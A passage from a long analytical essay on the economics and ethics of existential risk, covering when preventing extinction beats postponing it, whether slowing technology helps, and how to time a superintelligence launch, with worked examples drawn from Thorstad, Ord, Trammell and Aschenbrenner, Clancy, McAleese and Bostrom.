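Thorstad then changes the assumptions to see whether the value of prevention becomes astronomical. Making the next N centuries perfectly safe gains N centuries. Cutting the risk by 10% in every future century gains about 56 years if the risk starts at 20% per century. Later centuries might also be better than this one. If the value of a century grows with the square of the time elapsed, a 10% cut in this century's 20% risk is worth 4.5 of today's centuries. If it grows with the cube, as it might if settlers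 spread through space in all directions, the same cut is worth about 60. These gains are large, but much smaller than the billion-year futures people often have in mind.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a small change in risk. Bostrom has argued that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, is worth at least a hundred million lives, given 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad points out that this is a change in the cumulative risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting that long, the average risk must be below about two in a million per century. If the risk is 20% per century, the expected number of future lives falls from 10¹⁶ to four billion.

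The difference between postponing extinction and making it less likely can decide how to spend money. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of saving a year of life if governments spent $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its current level. They assumed that, without a catastrophe, a population of ten billion would last a million years. In their most favourable case, each year of life costs 12.5 cents. Thorstad adds a total extinction risk of 20% a century, which raises the cost to $50. If the programme lowers the risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250, compared with about $100 for the best work in global health.

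### Is the danger temporary?

These results depend on the risk staying the same. If the hazard rate is h₁ per hour for the next hour and h₂ per hour after that, removing all risk from the next hour gains h₁/h₂ hours. If the two rates are equal, the gain is one hour. If the risk now is a thousand times the later risk, the gain is a thousand hours, or about six weeks. If the risk is about to double, the gain is half an hour. So the comparison between prevention and postponement depends less on how high the risk is now than on how it compares with the risk later.

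Many people who worry about extinction expect the risk to fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan described a "time of perils", in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. Rethink Priorities' *Charting the precipice* calls this an important hypothesis among people concerned with existential risk. On this view, anyone who helps humanity survive the next century or two may secure it a very long future.

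Thorstad accepts that this could make prevention astronomically valuable, provided the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. The table shows the value of a 10% cut in this century's risk, assuming the risk is 20% a century until the danger passes.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 centuries | 0.4 | 0.1 |
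| 0.1% | 16 centuries | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 centuries | 26.9 | 0.1 |

If the danger lasts fifty centuries, safety afterwards adds almost nothing, because humanity is so unlikely to reach it. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend should put a lot of effort into surviving until Monday, but if the same daily risk lasted a whole year, their chance of surviving would be less than 1 in 10³⁵ and they would do better to enjoy the time left. Even the best case in the table falls well short of Bostrom's calculation. For one percentage point to be worth 10 million years, the risk would have to drop to about 1 in 10 million per century as soon as this century ended.

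The risk might fall that far if humanity grew wiser, as Sagan hoped, but Thorstad replies that familiar kinds of progress are too weak to reduce it so much. A united world would care about everybody's survival instead of one nation's, but even for a country with 5% of the world's people, that makes the stakes only twenty times larger. Governments could also give more weight to future generations, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

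Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000 over the next century, compared with 1 in 6 for total existential risk. A colony on Mars would offer little protection from a hostile superintelligence that had already taken over the Earth. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but they are probably thousands of years away, and at a risk of 20% a century humanity has only about an 11% chance of surviving the first thousand. Thorstad also doubts an economic model in which richer societies spend enough on safety to drive the risk down.

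The 2022 version of the paper calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". The later version says only that the arguments for it are inconclusive, and it sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the danger, for instance by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity that can manage the other risks. This omission is serious because many of the people who expect a high risk this century attribute much of it to AI, and a technology powerful enough to kill everyone might also be able to prevent extinction from other causes.

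Philosophers have also asked how probable the hypothesis needs to be. Thorstad's blog post *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) quotes Richard Yetter-Chappell, who argues that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high on average. The figures in the table support this. A 10% cut in risk is worth ten years if the risk is constant, but 16,000 years if the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01%. Someone who gives the first scenario a 99% chance and the second a 1% chance should value the cut at about 170 years, 160 of which come from the second scenario.

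Thorstad calls this move the "nontrivial probability gambit", and objects that 1% is far from a modest starting point. The versions of the hypothesis that produce enormous values combine several claims: that risk is now 10–20% a century, that it will fall within a few centuries, that it will fall by a factor of ten thousand or more, and that it will then stay low for a million years or longer without exception. Anyone can also invent a scenario with huge stakes, such as one in which everybody in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols, but being able to describe a scenario is not a reason to give it a 1% chance.

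In the comments under the post, Yetter-Chappell replies that the carols are nowhere near as credible as the time of perils, and that Thorstad has no right to treat scepticism as the default. The reply seems right about the carols. People have a lasting motive to keep themselves and their children alive, which is some reason to expect them to work at reducing the risk, and there is no comparable reason to expect the carols. But a motive doesn't guarantee success, let alone success for a million years. In the example above, the hopeful scenario contributes more than the constant-risk one if its probability is above about 1 in 1,600. A reader who gives each of the last three claims a 10% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, gets a probability of 1 in 1,000, just above that threshold.

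*Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving for a billion years. It also suggests that the annual risk of extinction may be much lower than the 0.1% the economist Nicholas Stern assumed, because Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that figure is at least ten times too high. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average at 0.1% a year and 10,000 at 0.01%, so someone who thinks the two rates equally likely should expect it to last 5,500 years. A longer expected future makes each percentage point of risk matter more. But if the annual risk is constant, an hour without risk still adds only an hour to that future. A long expected future supports Bostrom's case for prevention only if much of the danger is in the near term.

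### The Paradox of Doom

In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a greater danger of extinction could make people less willing to pay to prevent it.

In the model, everyone faces a constant risk m of dying in each period, and humanity faces a constant risk M of extinction. A selfish person gives a benefit t periods from now a weight of (1 − M)ᵗ(1 − m)ᵗ, because either event would prevent that person from enjoying it. Someone who cares equally about all their descendants, in a family that stays the same size, gives it a weight of (1 − M)ᵗ, because their children can enjoy the benefit if they die, but extinction would kill the children too.

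Believing in a higher extinction risk therefore makes people more impatient. A parent who thinks the risk is 0.1% a year gives a benefit fifty years away about 95% of its full weight. If the parent comes to believe the risk is 1% a year, the weight falls to about 61%. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who take extinction more seriously may invest less in the future, including in preventing extinction, which would make it even more likely. The impatience comes from not knowing when extinction will happen. In a version of the model where everyone knows the date, extinction does not raise the rate at which people discount the time before it.

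The paper allows an exception for measures that people believe would lower the risk, which they might still pay for. This exception is large, since hardly anyone would pay for a preventive measure they expected to fail. The equations treat M as fixed and don't include a way to reduce it, so the conclusion about prevention is an inference from the result about impatience. That conclusion also doesn't hold for every kind of prevention. In Thorstad's model, halving this century's risk is worth half a century whether the risk starts at 2% or 20%.

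The paradox is more convincing for slow measures. An institution that takes fifty years to make the world safer will achieve nothing if humanity dies out after forty, and the more likely that is, the less reason there is to build it. Faster measures don't have this problem. Growiec and Prettner suggest that people might be less impatient if they were persuaded that a particular step, such as pausing the development of dangerous AI capabilities, would work. They offer no data on how people respond to warnings of extinction, so it is unclear whether alarm alone makes anyone less willing to act.

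### When doom is nearly certain

Even if humanity has almost no chance of surviving the next few years, improving that chance may be worth more than adding hours, depending on how much time survival would bring. Suppose the chance of survival is one in a million and an effort could double it. If only the 40 years left to the average living person count, the effort gains 21 minutes in expectation, so a guaranteed extra hour would be better. If survival would bring a million years, the effort gains a year, and if it would bring a billion, the effort gains a thousand years.

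A low starting chance makes no difference to this calculation. Raising the chance of survival from one in a million to two in a million has the same expected value as raising it from 50% to 50.0001%. So even when extinction is nearly certain, the extra hour is the better choice only if every available effort would raise the chance of survival by less than the amount in the first table. That amount is 3 in a million for someone who counts 40 years and 1 in 10 trillion for someone who counts a billion. Nobody can estimate the effect of their work to within 1 in 10 trillion, or even be sure that an effect so small is positive.

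Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI will probably kill everyone, proposed a different measure in 2022. He thought that humanity was very unlikely to survive and that people should judge their efforts by how much they improve the log-odds of survival, an aim that *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* also describes. If the chance of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of the odds. In base 2, each doubling of the odds adds one unit, or bit.

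The expected time gained from one bit, a doubling of the odds of survival, depends heavily on the starting probability. If a million years are at stake, doubling the odds from a 50% chance of survival raises the chance to 67% and adds about 167,000 expected years. Doubling them from a one-in-a-million chance adds one year. The log-odds measure scores both changes equally, so it would be a poor guide for someone choosing between them who cared about expected time.

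Bits, which count doublings of the odds of survival, are more useful than expected value for tracking progress on a problem that needs many contributions. Twenty doublings would raise the odds from one in a million to slightly better than even. The first would add only one in a million to the chance of survival and the last about 17 percentage points, though each might take the same amount of work. If other people supply the other nineteen, a person who supplies one adds about 17 points to the final chance. If nobody else does anything, the same work adds almost nothing. The expected value of a contribution therefore depends on what other people are expected to do, while the number of bits stays the same.

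Yudkowsky called this way of working "dying with dignity". *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts the aim for the sake of argument but says the phrase is depressing and likely to demotivate people. It proposes "playing to your outs" instead, a term from card games for when a losing player looks for plays that could still win if the right cards turn up.

Time has no value of its own on the log-odds measure. A year's delay that lets researchers double the odds of survival scores one bit, and so does a discovery that doubles them overnight. If an asteroid were certain to kill everyone tomorrow and engineers could only delay the impact by an hour, their work would score zero, even though everyone would live an hour longer.

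## Whether slowing technology moves the end

Governments can slow down or speed up the technologies that might cause extinction, but whether this changes the date of extinction depends on the cause. Ord distinguishes two kinds of ending. An endogenous end moves with the pace of progress. If a certain invention would kill everyone soon after its discovery, making the discovery a year earlier brings extinction forward by a year. An exogenous end, such as one caused by an asteroid or the death of the Sun, comes on the same date however far people have progressed by then.

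### Moving all progress forward by a year

Ord imagines a burst of progress that puts humanity permanently a year ahead in everything, from science and the economy to moral norms. People skip a year at today's quality of life. If the end is exogenous, so that its date doesn't depend on progress, they gain an extra year at the final quality of life, which could be much higher. If the end is endogenous and also comes a year sooner, they reach the better years earlier but have one year fewer in total.

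Suppose humanity has 100 years left, and the value of life at time t is e^(0.02t), so that it starts at 1 and grows continuously at 2% a year. Moving ahead by a year loses the coming year, which is worth

∫₀¹ e^(0.02t) dt ≈ 1.0.

If the end is exogenous, humanity also gains a year at the far end of the curve, worth e² ≈ 7.4 times as much, for a net gain of about 6.5. The table also shows the opposite change, in which all progress stops for a year and then resumes.

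| Change | End moves with progress | End on a fixed date |
|---|---|---|
| All progress moves a year ahead | −1.0 | +6.5 |
| All progress stands still for a year | +1.0 | −6.3 |

Moving ahead is bad in expectation, and standing still is good, only if the probability that the end is endogenous is above about 86%. That threshold depends on how much better the last years are than this one. If they are ten times as good, a 10% chance of an exogenous end is enough to justify moving ahead. If they are only twice as good, it takes a 50% chance.

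So someone can be certain that later extinction is better, think there is an 80% chance that progress will cause extinction, and still have reason to speed progress up. In this example, the standstill has an 80% chance of giving humanity another year at today's standard and a 20% chance of depriving it of a year at a standard seven times as high. Even when a standstill postpones extinction, it only adds time as people live it today, which may be worth much less than the same amount of time at the end would have been.

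Ord doesn't estimate which kind of ending is more likely. A reply, *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress*, argues that even if the two are equally likely, people should act as if the ending will be exogenous. A civilisation that destroys itself was probably fragile, badly governed and confined to one planet, whereas one that lasts until something external ends it has probably spread widely and become wiser. Most of the value would therefore be in worlds where faster progress is good.

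This works if it means that the final years of long-lived civilisations are exceptionally good. A long life alone isn't enough, because the gain from moving ahead depends on how much better the last year is than the first, not on how many years lie between them. The reply also describes a case in which slowing down is better, where endogenous ends are fifteen times as likely and exogenous worlds only ten times as valuable. Faster progress might also make an endogenous end more likely, if people are more careless when they hurry.

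Discounting the future can reverse the result for an endogenous end. At a discount rate of 3% a year, moving ahead in the example gains about 0.9 units even though extinction comes a year sooner, because everything good arrives earlier and the lost year is a century away. Ord finds this defence of progress troubling because it amounts to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

### Objections to the argument

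The album comparison assumes that the early songs are good. Someone who thinks farmed animals' suffering makes each year bad overall, and who expects progress to end factory farming, would want to skip the current song even if that brought extinction forward. Few advocates of progress would defend it this way.

Another objection is that a society can't stand still. If growth stops, institutions may decay and populations shrink, which could leave people less able to cope with a pandemic or a supervolcano. A one-year standstill might turn into a long decline. Ord compares progress only with the same progress a year earlier, so one can accept the argument and still think progress is far better than stagnation and needs protecting.

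A head start is also unlikely to last. If a grant helps one laboratory make a discovery that another would have made six months later, the effect may vanish within a few years and leave the date of extinction unchanged. A full year's lead in everything, which no actual policy provides, should last much longer, because life in the year 3000 will depend on what people have learned and built by then, and hardly at all on the date itself.

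Progress might also lengthen the future by protecting people from natural disasters. Ord calls this intriguing but points out that natural extinction risk is small, while progress seems to be creating larger risks. This would also be a different argument for progress, based on how long humanity lasts instead of how well people live.

### Dangers that build up and dangers met once

Ord's two endings have definite dates, but real dangers come with probabilities. Following Bostrom, researchers separate state risk, which builds up for as long as humanity stays in a vulnerable condition, from transition risk, which people face once, when a technology arrives. Nuclear war is a state risk while countries keep large arsenals, and switching on the first superintelligence could be a transition risk. Leaving the vulnerable condition sooner reduces state risk, whereas waiting can reduce transition risk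 if people use the time to prepare.

If nobody uses a delay to make the technology safer, the delay only postpones a transition risk. But under a state risk of 0.1% a year, each extra year adds another 0.1% chance of catastrophe.

State risk therefore changes the value of moving ahead. Suppose the hazard rate is now 0.1% a year and depends only on how advanced technology is. If humanity moves ahead by a year, it still loses a year at today's quality, but it also avoids a 0.1% chance of losing everything that would have come later. Moving ahead is worthwhile if the expected future is worth more than about 1,000 years at today's quality. Whether it is worth that much depends, like the value of prevention, on whether the present danger is temporary.

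Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, build an economic model around this idea. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard rate at that level. The danger that humanity accumulates on its way through every level is

X = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA,

and the chance of avoiding a man-made catastrophe for good is e^(−X). Faster progress makes dA/dt larger and X smaller, because people spend less time at each dangerous level. If the only danger is 0.2% a year during a stage that lasts 50 years, the chance of getting through is about 90%. At twice the speed it is 95%, and at half the speed 82%. If progress stops halfway through, catastrophe is certain sooner or later. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might fall, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

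If advanced technology never becomes safe, X is infinite, and no change of speed can prevent a catastrophe, though it can still affect when the catastrophe comes. Suppose that technology today carries a risk of 0.1% a year, and that all later technology will carry 1%. Humanity would last 1,000 years on average if it stopped advancing now, and only about 100 once it reached the later stage. Both paths end in catastrophe, so their cumulative risk is the same, but anyone who thinks later extinction is better has a reason to stop. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy in cases like this.

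### Why a richer world might be safer

In the model, the danger eventually falls because safety is a luxury. A poor society adopts dangerous technologies because it badly needs what they produce. A rich society gains less from further consumption and has more to lose by dying, so it gives up more consumption for safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls as people get richer, a shape economists call a Kuznets curve.

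The strength of this effect depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being if γ is 1, and less than the doubling before if γ is higher. In the model, humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, with growth of 2% a year and a hazard rate of 0.1% a year today. With these values, the danger peaks about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe for good is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

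That gain depends on policymakers weighing consumption against safety correctly, even if they care little about the distant future. In the simulation, it is optimal for them to give up no consumption for safety until about the middle of this century. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit this is unappealing, though changing it need not affect the long run. They also stress that the model doesn't support leaving dangerous technology unregulated, since growth makes people safer partly by bringing strict regulation sooner.

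The result can also reverse if safety improves on its own schedule. In one of their examples, the hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a factor that falls over time as safety tools improve, at a pace nobody can speed up:

δ(t) = (1 + t)ᵏ × (1 + t)⁻².

If technology grows slowly, with k = 0.5, the accumulated danger is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14%. If it grows faster, with k = 1.5, the accumulated danger grows without limit and the chance of survival is zero. If AI safety research needs a certain number of years, however rich the world gets, that is a reason to think this example is closer to the truth than the main model.

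A comment in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that the case for speed fails if the peak of the danger is very high and still ahead, as it may be with advanced AI. In the basic model the height of the peak makes no difference, because people have to cross it anyway and do better to cross it quickly. But the comment also suggests lowering the peak by spending more on safety without slowing growth. If that takes time, a high peak is a reason to approach it slowly.

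Rivalry can also keep a rich world dangerous. A comment reproduced in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that fear of conquest can drive countries to spend on war and dangerous technology at any level of consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers AI that does nothing to reduce existential risk, and in that case faster growth raises the hazard rate. If γ is above 1, the same assumption that makes a rich society cautious, a planner in that model gains too little from extra wealth to accept more than a very small existential risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

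Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) say in the abstract of a newer version of their paper that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth makes people richer and safer. This is a good argument against stopping all technology forever, but a much weaker one against delaying one dangerous technology while the rest of the economy continues.

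Their result is weaker still for transition risk. Suppose that developing a technology takes ten experiments, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe. The total risk is 9.6% whether people do the experiments over ten years or over five, because working faster only brings the danger forward. If rushing doubles the risk of each experiment, the total rises to 18%. Stopping after five experiments avoids the risk from the other five, which is why stagnation can be safest when the danger comes from new discoveries.

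Good policy can make speed preferable again if one safety measure covers many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases costs the same whether two laboratories are doing risky work or twenty, so doing the risky work in a short time is cheaper. Protective equipment doesn't have this advantage, because every laboratory needs its own.

### Pausing science for a year

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks when pausing science for a year would be good. The danger is engineered viruses, not AI. Clancy assumes that science will soon enable small groups to make much deadlier viruses, and that everyone will then face an extra chance d of dying each year. A pause delays the start of this period by a year, but it also delays the benefits of science.

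A simplified version considers a child born just as the danger begins, and a future grandchild. An extra year of danger costs d of the child's expected lifetime well-being and, because the grandchild will never exist if the child dies, d of the grandchild's as well. A year of science raises the grandchild's lifetime well-being by about 0.125% through higher income and 0.261% through better health. The costs and benefits are equal when

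2d = 0.125% + 0.261%,

or d ≈ 0.2% a year. Clancy's preferred model puts the break-even point at 0.12%, slightly more than covid's toll in 2021 repeated every year.

Forecasts of the danger are much lower. Clancy derives them from a tournament of specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate short-term predictions). The superforecasters' answers imply an extra death rate of about 0.002% a year, and the biosecurity specialists' answers imply about 0.04%. At either rate, science should continue if the only danger is that many people die.

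The risk of extinction makes the answer less clear. The specialists' forecasts imply a 0.02% annual risk of extinction from engineered viruses, more than a hundred times the superforecasters' figure. In one version of the model, someone who trusts the specialists and values the future at more than 100 years of present welfare shouldn't want science to go faster. Someone who trusts the superforecasters would have to value the future enormously to reach the same conclusion. Only 14 biosecurity specialists took part, and nobody has a record of forecasting events like these, so the model doesn't show which group to believe. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

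The benefit of the pause also depends on what ends the danger. In the main model, science starts the dangerous period, but something else ends it, such as an AI-caused upheaval whose timing the pause doesn't change. A year's pause then removes a year of danger. If the defences come from science itself, the pause delays the end of the danger as well as its start, so people face just as many dangerous years. In that case, Clancy thinks it may be better to speed science up so that people spend less time in danger.

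### When to stop waiting for safer AI

Superintelligence combines both kinds of risk. It might kill everyone when it arrives, but a safe version could protect people from other dangers. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the transition risk, but the state risks build up in the meantime.

Let p(t) be the chance that a superintelligence launched at time t turns out to be safe, and λ the hazard rate from everything else until then. If people launch at time T, the chance of a good outcome is

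e^(−λT) × p(T).

Waiting improves this chance as long as p′/p, the proportional yearly improvement in p, exceeds λ. If an extra year of research would raise the chance of success from 50% to 51%, a proportional improvement of 2%, people should wait unless the other dangers exceed about 2% a year. If nobody is making AI safer, p isn't improving, and any other danger is a reason to launch now.

Suppose the transition risk starts at 50% and falls continuously at 10% a year. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best time to launch is after 39 years, when the transition risk has fallen to about 1%. The chance of a good outcome is then about 95%, compared with 50% for launching today. With a background risk of 1% a year, the best time is after 17 years, when the transition risk is still 9%.

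This rule counts only humanity's long-term survival, so it gives no weight to people who die during the wait. It also shows how a safety improvement could backfire. A government that feared being destroyed in a nuclear war might use a background risk of 1%, even though the risk to humanity as a whole is 0.1%. If researchers cut the transition risk from 15% to 5%, that government might launch at once, although humanity would do better to wait until the transition risk fell to 1%.

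*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese 2022) guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would carry a 50% existential risk, and that each year of research would lower this by one percentage point. Another year without superintelligence would add only about 0.003 percentage points of state risk from natural disasters (0.0001 points), nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. By these guesses, a year's delay would remove about 300 times as much risk as it added.

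The estimate of one point a year is the weakest figure. McAleese assumes that solving the problem would take about 50 years and that progress would be roughly steady, and calls the estimates very uncertain. Even if the benefit were ten times smaller, it would still be about thirty times the harm from delay.

More seriously, other dangerous technologies could arrive during the delay. Using estimates from Ord's book *The Precipice*, McAleese puts the combined risk this century from engineered pandemics and other future technologies at about 8%, close to the 10% for AI. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 0.09% a year, thirty times the state risk. Under the waiting rule, a delay would still be worthwhile as long as a year of research cut a 50% AI risk by more than about 0.05 percentage points. But the danger might not be spread evenly. If a technology that anyone could use to kill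 billions were due in five years, a ten-year delay to AI could be a bad mistake. McAleese thinks a delay of a thousand years would be acceptable if state risk were the only concern, but that these other technologies make even a few hundred years unwise.

### Slowing some technologies and not others

People rarely have to choose between speeding everything up and slowing everything down. McAleese quotes Bostrom's principle of differential technological development, which calls for holding back dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce it. One example is funding vaccines while discouraging research that makes viruses deadlier. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that this may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research would.

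The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than the dates. Suppose that superintelligence carries a 10% risk, that another technology carries an 8% risk, and that a safe superintelligence would remove the second risk if it came first. The table compares four possibilities.

| What happens | Risk from AI | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI arrives first | 10% | 10% |
| The other technology arrives first | 10% | 17% |
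| People delay only AI, and the other technology arrives first | 5% | 13% |
| People delay both, and AI still arrives first | 5% | 5% |

Delaying AI alone makes things worse in this case, even though researchers use the time to halve its risk. They would have to cut the risk to about 2% to make up for letting the other technology arrive first. Delaying both technologies avoids the problem.

Ord infers from the same idea that if advancing all progress would be bad, but advancing some parts of it would be good, then advancing the remaining parts is probably even worse than advancing everything. That could be a reason to favour moral and institutional progress, and perhaps to delay some scientific, technological and economic progress, a conclusion many people who campaign for progress would dislike.

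It may be impossible to tell harmful technologies from useful ones. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* points out that early nuclear physicists could have guessed that their work might lead to large explosives, but they learned only later that it would produce weapons able to destroy whole cities. Clancy quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can "separate the lions from the lambs". Von Neumann also thought that attempts to keep military science secret succeed for perhaps five years. Clancy replies that if AI could soon transform society, holding back a dangerous technology for even a few years could be quite valuable. For example, a five-year delay would be enough to protect people from a new virus if the vaccine took four years.

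## What waiting costs people who are alive now

About 170,000 people die every day, or roughly 7,000 an hour. If a safe superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths, every hour's delay in launching it would mean thousands of deaths it could have prevented. A rule based only on humanity's long-term survival gives those deaths no weight. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom instead counts only people who already exist and works out which launch date would give them the most life.

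Delaying extinction by an hour harms nobody, but delaying the launch of an AI by an hour can harm people who die during that hour and might otherwise have lived for centuries.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Critics of AI companies sometimes compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, in which a healthy person risks death for nothing. Bostrom compares it instead to surgery on a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but growing chance of dying each day. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it works, the patient gains many more years in better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, but might die before the operation.

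Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in a 2025 book that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. This is true of each person now alive, but their deaths would not mean that humanity dies out.

Even a surgeon who is sure that an operation would lengthen a patient's life needs the patient's consent. In the comments under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objects that the paper leaves the decision to a planner who adds up everyone's years without asking the patient. Bostrom replies that working out the trade-offs can inform the decision regardless of who should make it, and that he expects the real decision to come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't give anyone permission to act on the result.

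### The 97% threshold

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence, which is roughly a global life expectancy of 73 minus a median age of a little over 30. A safe superintelligence would cure ageing and keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live for another 1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability P of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

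(1 − P) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever P is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the threshold would be 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as years are now, it would be 67%.

Bostrom says in the comments that the 97% figure shows only when life expectancy goes up, not what risk is acceptable. Few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining years or kill them on the spot, although it would leave their life expectancy unchanged.

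The paper notes that P can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One commenter uses this to describe a deal in which 97% of people are certain to die and the other 3% get 1,400 years each. Under the formula, this deal is equivalent to a 97% risk of killing everyone, yet most people would find it monstrous. The commenter thinks the risk to everyone is even worse, because survivors of the deal could have descendants. Bostrom replies that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the lottery would leave people with very unequal lives. Both replies depend on things life expectancy doesn't measure, which rather supports the commenter.

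The benefits are also speculative, since nobody has reversed ageing in a human. But doubt about whether the medicine would work lowers the threshold less than one might expect. If a safe superintelligence had a 10% chance of delivering the 1,400 years, and otherwise left people with their 40, the average would be 176 years and the threshold would be 77%.

Doubt about who would get the medicine can matter much more. Another commenter imagines that only 3,000 billionaires live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four hours, which would justify a risk of about 1 in 80,000. Failure could also be worse than death, for instance if a few powerful people used the superintelligence to dominate everyone else forever. If one failure in ten condemned people to 1,400 years as bad as ordinary years are good, the threshold would fall from 97% to 88%.

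### When one more hour of waiting pays

The threshold compares launching now with never launching. People could instead wait while researchers make the system safer, so it helps to work out the benefits and harms of waiting one hour.

Delaying the launch by an hour gives everyone alive another hour before it, about 950,000 years of life in total. About 7,000 people die during that hour. If each would have lived 1,400 years after a safe launch, together they lose 9.9 million years, which must be multiplied by the chance that the launch would have been safe. At a 20% risk of extinction, the expected loss is 7.9 million years, or about 7 million after subtracting the 950,000 gained. Researchers can make up for this loss by using the hour to reduce the risk. Reducing it by one in a million saves 8,300 lives on average, or 11.6 million years, so the delay is worthwhile if they reduce the risk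 by more than about 0.6 in a million.

To put this generally, let m₀ be the yearly chance of dying before the launch and m₁ the yearly chance after a safe one. Waiting pays as long as

yearly fall in P > m₀(1 − P) − m₁.

The first term on the right is the loss from people dying before a launch that would have saved them. The second is the value of the extra time itself.

This follows from Bostrom's formula for the number of years people can expect if the launch happens at time t:

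E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − P(t)) / m₁.

The first part is life before the launch, and the second is life afterwards for those who survive until then. Differentiating E(t) gives the rule above. In the appendix to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r, so that P(t) = p₀e^(−rt) and the yearly fall is rP. Waiting then pays while P is above (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), and the best time to launch is

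t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

which is the paper's own result.

If P is above 1 − m₁/m₀, the right-hand side of the rule is negative, and an hour of waiting is worthwhile even if nobody uses it to make anything safer. With Bostrom's numbers, this threshold is the same 97%. So people who are almost certain that a launch would kill everyone can treat "an hour later is better" as a policy, at least for the sake of those now alive. Below the threshold, waiting has to make the launch safer, because an hour that adds no safety does the living more harm than good.

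How much a delay must improve safety to be worthwhile for people alive now depends on the death rate. About 62 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. Bostrom's model instead uses 1/40, or 2.5%, because that rate gives people an average of 40 more years of life.

| Risk from launching now | Fall needed per year, from actual deaths | Fall needed per year, in Bostrom's model |
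|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.67 percentage points | 2.4 percentage points |
| 20% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 0.08 | 0.43 |
| 98% | None | None |

The two rates differ because the model gives everybody the same chance of dying each year, whatever their age. The average lifespan comes out right, but too many of the deaths come early. At 2.5%, more than 200 million people would die in the first year, over three times the real number. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now. The actual death rate is therefore the better guide to how many people would die during a delay of a few years, though it will rise as today's population gets older.

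The choice of death rate can change the optimal delay from months to years. If the risk starts at 20% and researchers remove a tenth of what remains each year, the model's optimal delay is eight months. With a death rate of 0.75% instead, it is eleven years. If ageing had raised that rate to 1% by the time of the launch, it would be almost nine years. For short delays, the model greatly overstates the harm of waiting.

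### A dispute over 1% a year

A similar threshold came up in an online dispute about pausing AI. One participant imagined a ten-year pause that would cut the risk of an AI catastrophe from 2% to 1%. If AI could have saved the 68 million people who would die in each of those years, the pause would lead to 680 million deaths, or 8.3% of the world's population. But it would also lower the chance of everyone dying by one percentage point, which would save about 83 million lives on average.

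The other participant, who favoured slowing AI down, conceded that a pause is bad if future lives count for nothing and each year of it lowers the risk by less than about one percentage point. They expected a year of pausing to lower the risk by notably more than that, but doubted that a true pause was possible.

Even on the first participant's figures, a pause that halved the risk within about fifteen months would be worthwhile. The threshold of 1% a year is also too strict when AI is very dangerous. If a launch has a 50% chance of killing everyone, half of the people who die during a pause would have died anyway, so counting actual deaths, the pause needs to cut the risk by only 0.3 percentage points a year. McAleese guesses that a year of research would take one point off a 50% risk, which is well above that threshold but slightly below the 1.2 points that Bostrom's model requires. Nobody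 has measured how fast a pause would reduce the risk, so counting deaths alone can't settle the dispute.

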